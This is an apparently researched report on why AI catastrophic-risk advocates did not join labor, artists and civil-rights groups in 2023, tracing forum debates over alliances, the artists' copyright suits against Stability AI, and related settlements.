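# Why AI catastrophic-risk advocates and labor, artists and civil-rights groups did not join forces in 2023

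## The groups and what each wanted from AI policy in early 2023

In 2023 several groups tried, mostly separately, to restrain the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. On 2 May the Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood's screenwriters, began a strike with limits on AI among its demands. The Markup's *The Writers’ Strike Over AI Is Bigger Than Hollywood* (2023) gives the number of strikers as 11,500, and according to Disconnect's *The act of writing is not typing* (2023) the strike lasted until 27 September.

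By spring 2023, visual artists were already suing the makers of image generators, and civil-rights groups had fought police use of facial recognition for years. These groups all had complaints against technology companies, often the same few. Yet there is no known joint campaign from that spring between the people behind the pause letter and any of the other groups. Whether they missed a chance to work together depends on what each group wanted and what it could have offered the others.

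### Catastrophic-risk advocates

Catastrophic-risk advocates are people and organisations mainly concerned that advanced AI could kill very many people or escape human control. Most of them call their field "AI safety". Three organisations did much of the public work in 2023. The Future of Life Institute had written one of the earliest sets of principles for AI. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), sent to a United Nations envoy in March, mentions its large network of AI researchers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was the oldest and most pessimistic of the three. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that spring that if anybody built a too-powerful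 AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

Their demands went beyond a pause. On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023), a brief for governments. Stein-Perlman's *FLI report* (2023) lists its seven recommendations: outside audits and certification, control of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm that AI causes, measures against leaks of AI models, more money for technical safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content.

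These advocates' influence came from their standing as experts. Famous scientists and technologists signed their letters, and officials took their calls. They had no workforce that could strike and very few members who would march. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that six months after the letter calling for a pause, no laboratory had paused, but the letter had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and the White House had since secured safety commitments from technology executives.

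Much of the field's early money and talent came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The movement's largest funder of work on AI risk was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare and have no particular interest in AI. Those interested in AI often also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority.

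Longtermists argue that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, that there could be enormously many of them, and that some things done today affect whether they will live at all, or live well. If ten trillion people could still be born, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten million lives on average, more than almost any charity could hope to save. The philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential catastrophe" comes from this way of thinking. It means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent ruin as well as extinction.

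Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within twenty years can fear it out of concern for people already born, without counting future lives. But counting future lives did affect how some advocates saw the other groups, because a biased hiring tool or a lost commission seems minor compared with ten trillion lives.

### The groups that worked on present harms

AI ethics researchers study present harms, the damage AI does now, including discrimination, lost work, copied art, deepfakes, surveillance, labor exploitation and concentrated power. They were the group most like the catastrophic-risk advocates, since both relied on research and expert standing. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google forced her out over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Joy Buolamwini, who had shown that commercial face-analysis software did worst on darker-skinned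 women, founded the Algorithmic Justice League. The AI Now Institute, in New York, concentrated on corporate power, and the Los Angeles Times column *The writers' strike is only the beginning* (2023) drew on its finding that a few firms control the resources AI needs. These researchers wanted binding rules for systems already in use. AI Now's later *A Roadmap for Action* describes the institute's aim more bluntly as a fight over power, and includes talk of existential risk among the narratives that are "often disconnected from people's material realities".

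Unions worried about who would control the new tools at work. According to Disconnect, screenwriters did not necessarily believe the software was any good, but they expected studios to use it to gain power over writers. They wanted limits on it written into their contract, which was a recent demand. In *Reflections on the WGA Strike, AI and Where We Go from Here*, John Lopez recalled helping the guild's AI working group and fearing that negotiators would drop such a complex subject once bigger issues came up. The writers could put pressure on studios by striking. Unions could also offer politicians votes, with uneven success. Tech Policy Press' *Missing AI Leadership on Labor Policy* describes a Teamsters-backed bill to keep a driver present in self-driving trucks, which the California Assembly passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

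Visual artists objected that AI companies had trained image generators on their work without asking or paying, and that they were now losing commissions to the output. The illustrator Molly Crabapple told the Los Angeles Times that every day another place that used to hire artists had turned to the image generator Midjourney, and that illustrators "have to fight now". Artists wanted companies to get their consent and pay them. Most illustrators are freelancers with no single employer to strike against, so they went to court.

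Civil-rights groups came to AI through their work on policing, hiring, lending and housing. They could point to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him. They wanted police use of such systems banned or strictly limited, and discrimination law enforced when a machine makes the decision. They worked through lawsuits, local ordinances and their members' votes. San Francisco had already barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019.

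Child-safety groups focused mainly on social media. Their main federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, which senators reintroduced in May 2023, would have given online platforms duties towards minors. The groups' influence came from parents, some of them bereaved, whom legislators of both parties found hard to turn away. AI chatbots became a main concern for these groups only later.

### What would count as a coalition

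Groups would show they were allies through a shared demand, joint signatures, shared money or staff, and members who turn out for one another's causes, not just by disliking the same companies.

A shared demand means that two groups knowingly ask the same decision-maker for the same thing. The groups' positions often overlapped in 2023, but overlap alone is not a shared demand. An artist could have supported the Future of Life Institute's calls for liability and for identifying AI-generated content, and an AI ethics researcher could have supported its call for outside audits. But the institute's seven recommendations included nothing on bargaining rights or on permission to train on other people's work, which were what the writers and the artists most wanted. The pause letter did not create a shared demand either. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence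 race* (2023) reported that the letter's signatories named disinformation and the automation of jobs alongside more catastrophic dangers. However, they asked for nothing on either issue that a union could have presented to its members as a gain.

Signatures are the easiest of the four to give. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the names of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, alongside that of the Future of Life Institute. Money and staff are harder to give, and getting members to demonstrate for another group's cause is probably the hardest. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London march in early 2026 at which the head of PauseAI, a protest group seeking a halt to AI development, told a crowd drawn from safety, labor and art groups that "We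 do not agree on everything."

The groups that worked on present harms had thin ties to one another around the 2023 writers' strike. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the big technology companies, published an undated page, *Support Workers, Not AI*, that asked readers to back the writers and linked to the AFL-CIO and a DAIR video. No similar appeal by a catastrophic-risk organisation has turned up, though one may exist.

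### The charge of a missed chance

Most of the people who say catastrophic-risk advocates should have sought allies want them to succeed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* collects several versions of this complaint from the spring of 2026. Alex McCoy, who handles relations with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that the cause will never match the industry's money unless it joins constituencies that can lend it power. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, describes the field today as "islands". Akshyae Singh, co-founder of a training programme for people who make videos about AI risk, complains that the field will not try anything without firm proof that it works, and that most of the world has no voice in it. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had already written in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that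 the Hollywood strikes, walkouts by Google workers and the anger over Williams's arrest had never connected. From the populist left, *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) urged advocates to treat AI safety as one more fight against corporate power.

All of this is strategic advice given at least two years after the events. None of these critics offers evidence that a union or an artists' group was open to an alliance in the spring of 2023.

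Interviews from the time provide some better evidence. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them, among other things, what big mistakes the field had made. Nine cited too much abstract theory. Eight said the field was too insular, a criticism that included its neglect of alliances with other groups. Holly Elmore, who later ran PauseAI's US branch, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that some people wanted to work only with people who thought like them.

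The eight who complained of insularity meant different things. Two were talking about AI ethics researchers, two about academia, two about the social sciences and other disciplines, and two about off-putting jargon. In McLean's account, nobody mentions a union, an artist or a civil-rights group, which may be a sign of how distant those groups were.

The two who raised AI ethics said that colleagues had dismissed concerns about racism, sexism and concentrated power because extinction was "infinitely more important", a judgment that follows from longtermist reasoning. Adam Gleave, who leads the research group FAR AI, thought this was a practical mistake because both sides wanted more testing, independent audits and safety conditions before release. McLean compares the two sides to environmentalists, some of whom care most about birds and others about sea levels, but who still have more in common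 with each other than with an oil company.

The survey's sample is small and lopsided. Everyone in it already took existential risk from AI seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. "Eight respondents" means at least eight held the view, since McLean did not ask everyone about every theme. The survey is decent evidence that insiders noticed the problem while it was happening, but it doesn't show how common the attitude was or whether it lost anybody an ally.

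### Four rival explanations

One possible explanation is that catastrophic-risk advocates never asked the other groups to join them. In *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay, an activist writes that "almost no major AI safety organization" had done any coalition-building, with PauseAI the only exception until recently. The essay also describes a new coalition in Pittsburgh that has signed up two unions of about a thousand members each, so at least some unions join when someone with the right connections asks. A record of invitations from 2023 would count against this explanation.

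Perhaps the other groups would have refused to join forces. Many on the left regard warnings of extinction as criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts, and so spreads, a technology seller's exaggerated claims about its power. This view was still common enough in 2026 that the socialist magazine Jacobin published *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, which argues against it. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, a post about McLean's survey, had heard that AI ethics researchers were uncooperative when approached. The same commenter wondered whether advocates were "just bad at politics". The report about researchers is hearsay, and it doesn't show how screenwriters or illustrators would have responded. The signatures of 2026 show that at least some unions had no permanent objection.

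Or advocates may have considered an alliance and judged it harmful. Their worry was dilution, in which a campaign takes on its allies' demands and its own demands about catastrophic risk are weakened or lost. Anton Leicht made this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He argues that few people will march over loss of control, so a popular movement has to run on jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. He also argues that useful safety policy changes with the technology while a movement keeps its slogans, so the slogans crowd out useful policy and the experts lose credibility by association.

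Leicht, however, argues against a mass movement built around AI safety. The essay recommends narrow, independent groups instead, and gives labor and artists' copyright as possible subjects. Someone who held this view in 2023 could still have helped the writers or the illustrators. The essay also dates from 2025, so it can show that the worry was coherent but not that anyone acted on it in 2023.

Finally, the other groups may have had better routes of their own. The writers had a contract up for renewal, employers who needed scripts, and thousands of people ready to strike. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* recounts how they won protections from AI. A letter from computer scientists would probably have added little. This explanation fits the Teamsters less well, since they lost to a governor's veto and might have benefited from more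 allies in Sacramento. It fits the illustrators worst, because they could not strike and their lawsuits would take years.

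## The argument over allying with artists and critics, December 2022 to March 2023

Leicht warned about dilution in 2025, but catastrophic-risk advocates were already arguing about allies in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They argued mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them discuss strategy. One writer wanted to slow AI down, another warned against allying with artists to do so, and a third wanted a broad alliance against the AI companies.

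### Earlier proposals from academics

Researchers had been looking for common ground for some time. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that people worried about AI's near-term effects and people worried about its long-term effects seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law, where judges sometimes agree on a ruling without agreeing on the principle behind it. For example, an AI ethics researcher might support outside audits to find bias and a catastrophic-risk advocate might support them to find dangerous abilities, without either conceding that the other's worry matters more.

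In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) tried to connect worries about current AI with worries about catastrophe. They argued that AI already in use could be an "existential risk factor", Ord's term for something that may not destroy humanity's potential by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. War between great powers is the usual example. AI already in use gives states more power over the citizens they watch, for instance, and rivalry between countries over AI could discourage safety precautions.

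If they are right, a campaigner against facial recognition is also doing a little to prevent catastrophe. But they offered this as a hypothesis, and a longtermist could accept it and still think the effect far too small to change anyone's priorities. Both papers were also about cooperation among scholars, which is much easier than cooperation with a union.

### Grace's case for slowing AI

People who want to stop something need allies more than people who want to solve a technical problem. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (22 December 2022) that people who feared extinction had long dismissed the idea of slowing AI as hopeless or extreme. She pointed out that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection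 killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

The usual objection was that a rival would race ahead. Grace answered with a game in which two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. A player loses 1 point by building. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10 points. If the world survives and only one player built, that player takes 10 points from the other.

A lone builder can therefore expect to lose 1, the cost of building, because the chances of gaining and losing 10 are equal. If neither player builds, neither loses anything. But if only one builds, the other loses 10 whatever happens, and could reduce that expected loss to 6 by building too. Each player does best by copying the other. Grace made up the numbers, and a much smaller chance of disaster would make the game an ordinary arms race again, so it shows only that racing is not automatically the sensible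 choice.

The passage most relevant to allies is a short one on bad regulation. Many advocates feared that ignorant officials would write the wrong rules. Grace replied that ignorant rules slow industries down every day, because people need to understand much less about an activity to hold it up than to run it well. For example, public dislike had impeded genetic engineering even though most people didn't know how it works. By this reasoning, an illustrator's motive for opposing AI hardly matters, as long as the opposition slows AI down. Grace also noted that many people outside the AI safety community had a stake in the matter and could act where advocates worried about upsetting friends at AI companies. But Grace did not propose an alliance with artists in the post, and only tentatively favored slowing AI.

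One LessWrong reader suggested allying with the movements for privacy, inclusion and digital democracy, which already opposed the direction AI was taking. Another replied that a movement that considers AI takeover nonsense would ask for European-style privacy law, not a ban on training a model with $10 billion of hardware instead of $10 million, and might even discourage such a ban. A third, who had done privacy advocacy in the 1990s, thought the privacy movement had failed to stop companies and governments from collecting data but had done better at limiting what they may do with it.

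### Barnett's objection

Four days after Grace's post, Matthew Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, argued that advocates should not adopt the policies of people who opposed AI for other reasons. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and Barnett used "neo-luddites" mainly for digital artists. They had just staged a mass protest on ArtStation, a portfolio website, and some were raising money for a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. Barnett sympathised with many of Grace's arguments and had no objection to telling artists, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason." But he objected to advocates backing the artists' own rules as better than nothing.

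Barnett began with the premise that AI progress depends on computing power, data and better algorithms. A rule that restricts only one of these lets the others advance, so it affects both the kind of AI that companies build and how soon they build it. Some kinds will be easier to control than others. Barnett therefore concluded that advocates should want rules that slow dangerous work more than they slow safety research.

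Artists, however, did not share the worry about extinction, so any rules they designed would reduce that risk only by coincidence.

Barnett also thought that a country would find it difficult to replace one system of AI regulation with a better one, so advocates should not settle for a weak proposal unless it was their only chance. This is the most general argument in the post, since it applies to any ally with a different aim, but it is thinly supported. Barnett gives no example of a bad technology law that kept out a better one. A first law can also make a second easier to pass, and one commenter expected copyright rules for image generators to set precedents that lawmakers could reuse for other kinds of AI.

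Finally, Barnett suggested that the artists' rules might do harm. If Congress rewrote copyright law so that companies could train commercial models only on very freely licensed material, talking to a model might feel like talking to somebody from more than 95 years ago. Safety researchers could also lose access to data they needed. Quintin Pope agreed in the comments that such limits were dangerous, because language models pick up human values mainly by imitating what people write. Pope also thought the limits were unfair to the people whose writing would be left out.

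Barnett allowed one large exception. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, joining "vaguely friendly groups" and helping them pass bad rules would be "desperate, but sensible". Someone who expected very powerful AI before December 2027, five years after the post, could therefore accept all of Barnett's premises and still decide to ally with artists.

Barnett also disagreed with the artists about what was valuable, in ways that would probably have made an illustrator feel unwelcome as an ally. In the post, Barnett wrote that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be worth far more than the incomes lost to it, and expected most LessWrong readers to agree. In the comments, Barnett accepted that society should in theory compensate people harmed by useful technology, but saw no fair way to do it.

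### Backing a measure or backing a movement

In the best reply to the post, Lauro Langosco wrote that it would be bad to adopt whatever another group proposed, but that a successful alliance would find the interests the groups share and push for those. Another commenter said Barnett had argued against handing power to the neo-luddites, which nobody had suggested, rather than against working with them for a particular purpose.

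Barnett partly conceded, saying the post was a call for caution, not for refusing all collaboration. When David Manheim pressed for a concrete example, Barnett said people should not donate to the artists' lobbying fund, and Manheim agreed that donating to it would not be effective. Their disagreement was much smaller than the post's title suggests.

Jaime Sevilla assessed the policies artists were likely to ask for. Labels on AI-generated content seemed slightly good for safety, and advocates had already called for them. Sevilla was unsure about ending copyright protection for AI images and about making training data strictly opt-in. The data most useful for safety research, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was probably not public, so tighter copyright would not take it away. Sevilla also raised a possibility that Barnett had missed, that if companies could sell training data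 without others copying it freely, they might build more large datasets, and AI might not slow down much.

A commenter called c.trout thought Barnett had misdescribed the artists. According to c.trout, they wanted companies to get permission or pay, as the music industry already expected, and c.trout had heard nobody call for a ban on collecting ordinary web text. If c.trout was right, the model that talks like somebody from another century is an unlikely result. Another commenter, Dzoldzaya, replied that advocates would be lucky to get a seat at the table and could not wait for an ideal rule.

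Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, suspected that existing methods might reach dangerous AI by brute force, using enormous amounts of data and computing power. A well-understood design that humans could control might need less. If so, a limit set between the two amounts would block the dangerous route and leave the safe one open. A limit strict enough to block both would only delay the danger, because as it was gradually lifted, an uncontrolled version of the better design would become possible before the controlled one. Nobody knew any of these amounts, so Kosoy could not say whether a given restriction would help.

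On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett's post also appeared, a reader who had organised climate protests asked how anyone knew that the artists would reject a good AI safety policy. The reader proposed finding such a policy, explaining to the artists how it would solve their problem too, and working with those who agreed. There is no sign in either discussion that anyone had yet tried this.

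### Futerman's shared battle

On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Gideon Futerman's *We are fighting a shared battle* (2023) made a much broader case for working together. Futerman's field was solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Small coalitions with little money had held back its development for a decade or more.

Futerman argued that the harms have one cause, the power of a few companies to make decisions for everyone without oversight. AI ethics researchers often called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together without understanding them. The phrase came from the paper over which Google forced Gebru out. If that description was right, the pursuit of human-level AI was an excuse for imposing defective systems on people, and if the models were instead close to superintelligence, it might kill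 everyone. Either way, the same companies were responsible, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, and the same remedies would help. Futerman listed limits on computing power, competition law, liability for harmful outputs and support for copyright suits. Visual artists had filed the first of those suits two months earlier.

Nothing in the essay required anyone to give up a belief or close an existing project. But it was mainly an appeal to two groups of experts, and it contained little about what a union or an illustrators' association would want in return.

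David Mathers objected that it matters greatly which account of AI is true. If there is no risk from superintelligence, the harms are much smaller, and the benefits may outweigh them. Wind farms harm wildlife too, Mathers wrote, and may still be worth building. Futerman replied that the essay was for people who already thought the risks too high. That answers Mathers, but it means the argument cannot persuade anyone undecided about AI. A reader named keller_scholl doubted that the remedies would work, since the US and China both treated AI as a national priority. Persuading them to give up a militarily useful technology while tensions were rising would be unprecedented, keller_scholl wrote.

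Another reader said that both camps would support testing AI systems but disagree seriously about what to test for. The same reader feared that people would stop saying true things that their allies find strange. Another commenter replied that a coalition probably does make clear thinking somewhat harder, but that it also brings in knowledge its members lack. Campaigners had the same dispute over real documents in 2025 and 2026.

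### From blog posts to organisations' decisions

None of the three writers was announcing an organisation's policy. Barnett mentions friends who favored working with neo-luddites, so the idea was in circulation, but the post is not evidence that any organisation considered and rejected it. Grace's post gives a little more evidence of contact with an organisation. Grace thanks 28 people by name for discussion or encouragement, including Jaan Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, two founders of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter three months later. Some of the people behind the letter had therefore probably discussed slowing AI with Grace, but no record has turned up that they discussed artists. The circle was also small, as Grace and Futerman both thank Maas, the co-author of the 2021 proposal.

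In a later review of Grace's post on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, the reviewer recalled that they and many others took up slowing AI as a goal at around that time. The reviewer thought allying with people worried about jobs, copyright or disinformation was "probably even a good call", but was uneasy because the same complaints would justify opposing a lot of other technology. This worry is different from dilution, because an ally who accepted every demand on catastrophic risk would still be making arguments that the reviewer thought were wrong.

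### A consent rule and a computing license compared

Comparing two hypothetical rules makes it easier to judge whether the remedies coincide. One would require developers to get permission from the owners of the work they train on, as many artists wanted. The other would require a license, conditional on safety tests, for any training run that uses more than $10 million of computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Stability AI's chief executive put the computing cost of the first Stable Diffusion, the image generator at the center of the artists' complaints, at about $600,000, well below the license threshold.

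| System | Consent rule | License above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator trained on scraped art for $600,000 | Applies | Does not apply |
| Image generator trained on pictures its owner has licensed | Already satisfied | Applies only if the run is very large |
| Language model of GPT-4's size trained on web text | Applies | Applies |
| Larger model trained on bought or machine-generated data | Mostly satisfied | Applies |
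| Hiring tool trained on a company's own records | Rarely applies | Does not apply |

The consent rule addresses unpaid copying. It does less to prevent lost work, because a company that owns a large picture library could comply and still undercut illustrators. It would not stop most deepfakes either, since the photographer usually owns the picture, not the person in it. It would affect the risk of losing control of AI only indirectly, by making large models more expensive and perhaps delaying them. A company with enough money or machine-generated data could still build them.

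The license addresses the danger that catastrophic-risk advocates saw, but it does nothing for illustrators or for job applicants rejected by biased tools. It also has weaknesses as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. One LessWrong reader guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring human-level AI slightly sooner, because researchers would turn from size to better algorithms. A license is milder than a ban, but it gives companies some of the same incentive.

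A commenter under Barnett's post quoted a different concern from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah worried that public pressure might restrict the companies that talk about human-level AI and employ safety teams, but miss those that say they are only building tools. A threshold measured in computing power largely avoids this problem because it applies whatever a company calls its product. Chris Leong objected that copyright restrictions might slow responsible Western projects without affecting less responsible ones elsewhere. His objection applies to both copyright restrictions and computing thresholds unless other countries adopt them.

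Only the GPT-4-sized model trained on web text clearly falls under both rules. Very few companies could afford to build one in early 2023, but they included the ones Futerman and most catastrophic-risk advocates were most worried about. So Barnett was wrong if "coincidence" means that the artists' rule would rarely affect a dangerous developer, but he was right that the rule would not make that developer's model any safer.

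The two groups could have asked for a single license that required safety tests and proof of consent for the training data. Safety advocates would have gained supporters by accepting the consent requirement, which did not concern them. Artists would have gained a claim against the largest companies, but the $600,000 image generator that was taking their commissions would not have needed a license.

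## Visual artists' lawsuits against image generators, from January 2023

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed a class action in San Francisco over the image generator Stable Diffusion. They sued its developer, Stability AI, along with Midjourney and the online gallery DeviantArt, whose own generators allegedly relied on it. The artists were asking a court to enforce consent for the use of their work before lawmakers had written a rule about it. The suit therefore offered a possible way to slow AI without waiting for new legislation. A few catastrophic-risk advocates noticed, and one tried to raise money for similar suits.

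### How developers turn scraped pictures into a model

Developers train image generators on captioned pictures. Stability used LAION-5B, a dataset that a German non-profit assembled by scraping the web, with some of the funding coming from Stability. LAION-5B lists the web addresses of more than five billion pictures but doesn't contain the pictures, so anyone who trains on it must first download a copy of each one. The training software then adds random noise to the copies, and the developer adjusts a neural network until it can predict the noise well enough to remove it. Given a text prompt, the finished network can start from pure noise and remove it in steps until a new picture appears.

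Users of image generators can include an artist's name in a prompt. Ortiz (2023), in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, estimated that they had put the name of the Polish illustrator Greg Rutkowski into prompts about 400,000 times by December 2022.

US copyright does not protect a style, so the artists had to base their claims on copying. They eventually alleged that developers copied the pictures to train on them, that the finished model is itself a copy because it contains the pictures in compressed form, that anyone who distributes the model therefore distributes the pictures, and that the developers encourage users to generate infringing images. Only the first claim is easy to show, since downloading a picture makes a copy of it. The developers' main answer is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as whether the new use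 has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

The claim that the model is a copy of its training images can't be true of all of them, because the model is too small. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, boasted of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. But two gigabytes spread over five billion images is 0.4 bytes each, less than a computer needs to store one letter. The model may still hold copies of a few. Ortiz cited a study from the University of Maryland and New York University which estimated that about 1.88% of generated images closely reproduced pictures in the dataset.

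### Andersen v. Stability AI since 2023

In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed most of the complaint, which lumped the defendants together and did not make clear what a "compressed copy" was. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures with the Copyright Office, which US authors must do before they can sue. Their lawyers had conceded the point in July, a week after Ortiz told the Senate about the suit. Andersen had registered sixteen collections, and Orrick let one claim proceed, that Stability had infringed her copyrights by copying her work for training.

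The artists filed again with seven more plaintiffs, including Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they accused of helping to train a version of Stable Diffusion. This time Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), his August order, he wrote that storing a work as a mathematical representation did not rule out a claim of copying. He also let the artists argue that Stability had induced infringement, partly because of Mostaque's boast. He dismissed the claim that developers had unlawfully removed signatures and captions, because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to a plaintiff's picture. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the order decided only that the claims could be tested on the evidence.

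That test is still some way off. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether either side should win without a trial. The suit will be more than four and a half years old by then. It has no trial date, and the artists asked for the latest delays. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these cases, calls it the first copyright suit against generative AI companies and a relatively slow one.

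### Getty and the owners of picture libraries

Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability in London at about the same time as the artists. It had much more money than the artists and got a judgment sooner, but it lost on copyright. Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain (Tobitt 2025). The judge then rejected the argument that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported, holding that a model that does not store the pictures is not a copy of them.

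Getty took that point to the Court of Appeal in late 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. The High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* had the order state that Getty had abandoned the training claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

Getty's American suit, over more than 12 million photographs, is at an earlier stage. A California judge let most of it proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) describes a case over about 104,000 licensed photographs of cars. These plaintiffs own large libraries and could reach a deal with a developer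 that pays them. An illustrator who wants an image generator to stop imitating her has less to gain from such a deal.

### What the artists asked of Congress

Ortiz is a concept artist, someone who designs how characters and settings look before a film or game goes into production. According to Fortune (2023), she designed the costume for Marvel's *Doctor Strange*. She also sat on the board of the Concept Art Association, which represents artists in entertainment. In December 2022 the association began raising money for a Washington lobbyist. This was almost certainly the fundraiser that Barnett and Manheim agreed was not worth a donation. Concept Art Association's *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies* lists about 5,200 donors who gave $285,560, an average of about $55.

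The association wanted generators of pictures, sound and film to use only public-domain or purchased material. It also wanted companies to pay artists for past use and to remove their work from existing models by "algorithmic disgorgement", which means destroying models built from wrongly obtained data. Ortiz was more moderate when she testified to a Senate subcommittee on 12 July 2023. She asked Congress to make developers disclose their training data and get consent before using anyone's work, and to let people sue in federal court for fixed damages. She said twice that she was not opposed to AI.

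Parts of this might have interested catastrophic-risk advocates. Ortiz warned that nurses, teachers and accountants could be next, and she wanted technical experts who had never worked for AI companies to help set policy. Her demand for consent was not limited to particular kinds of model, but the association's demand for public-domain training covered only models that specialise in pictures, sound, film or people's likenesses, so it would not have applied to a text model such as GPT-4.

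The association joined the Copyright Alliance and the Human Artistry Campaign, and Ortiz consulted researchers at DAIR, Gebru's institute. The association says it also met the staff of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, whose framework for AI legislation later included a promise to help creators on copyright. The association was raising funds and had reason to exaggerate its influence, but its long, detailed list of meetings includes no AI safety organisation.

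### A request for $40,000

Remmelt Ellen had co-founded AI Safety Camp, which trained newcomers to safety research. In the summer of 2023 Ellen asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors back public proposals. The proposal, *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, assumed that making powerful AI controllable would take decades, if it was possible at all, while companies were enlarging their models every year. Ellen argued that lawsuits could slow the companies under existing laws, without an international agreement. Ellen also hoped that funding creators' cases would repair relations with artists and AI ethics researchers.

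Ellen wanted $40,000 for six months' work. Other items, including $45,000 to prepare a European copyright case, would have brought the total to $218,000. Ellen had already talked to several artists' and writers' groups, including the Concept Art Association, the Authors Guild and the National Association of Voice Actors. At a meeting in Brussels, the head of litigation at a longtermist organisation had decided to "probably" hire two experts to study European legal routes, if a donor would pay. So at least one catastrophic-risk advocate approached the other groups in 2023, and people there were willing to talk, though Ellen did not report what they thought about extinction.

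A commenter, J C, asked how suing companies would cause less conflict than cooperating with them. J C also objected to giving money to someone who publicly insulted effective altruists, quoting a post by Ellen about "the longtermist AI con game". J C would rather have paid Ellen to lead a protest march. Ellen answered that a decade of cooperation had mostly helped the companies grow. Another commenter, Kerry Vaughan, thought refusing money to a critic would set a bad precedent and offered $500 outside the site as a reward for courage.

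The proposal's public record shows no grant. In *Fifteen Lawsuits against OpenAI*, a post the following year, Ellen wrote that donors had "almost funded" a legal research project, apparently the one from Brussels, and that the European Guild for AI Regulation, an artists' campaign, was "seriously underfunded". No evidence has turned up that a large AI safety funder paid for a creator's lawsuit in 2023, although $218,000 was small for a field that spent tens of millions of dollars a year.

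### What a copyright win costs a developer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best test of Ellen's idea. Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) describes how the company built a library partly from books it had bought and scanned and partly from pirate websites. BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* summarises Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling that training Claude on books was fair use but keeping the pirated library was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the lawyers' share at about $101.5 million.

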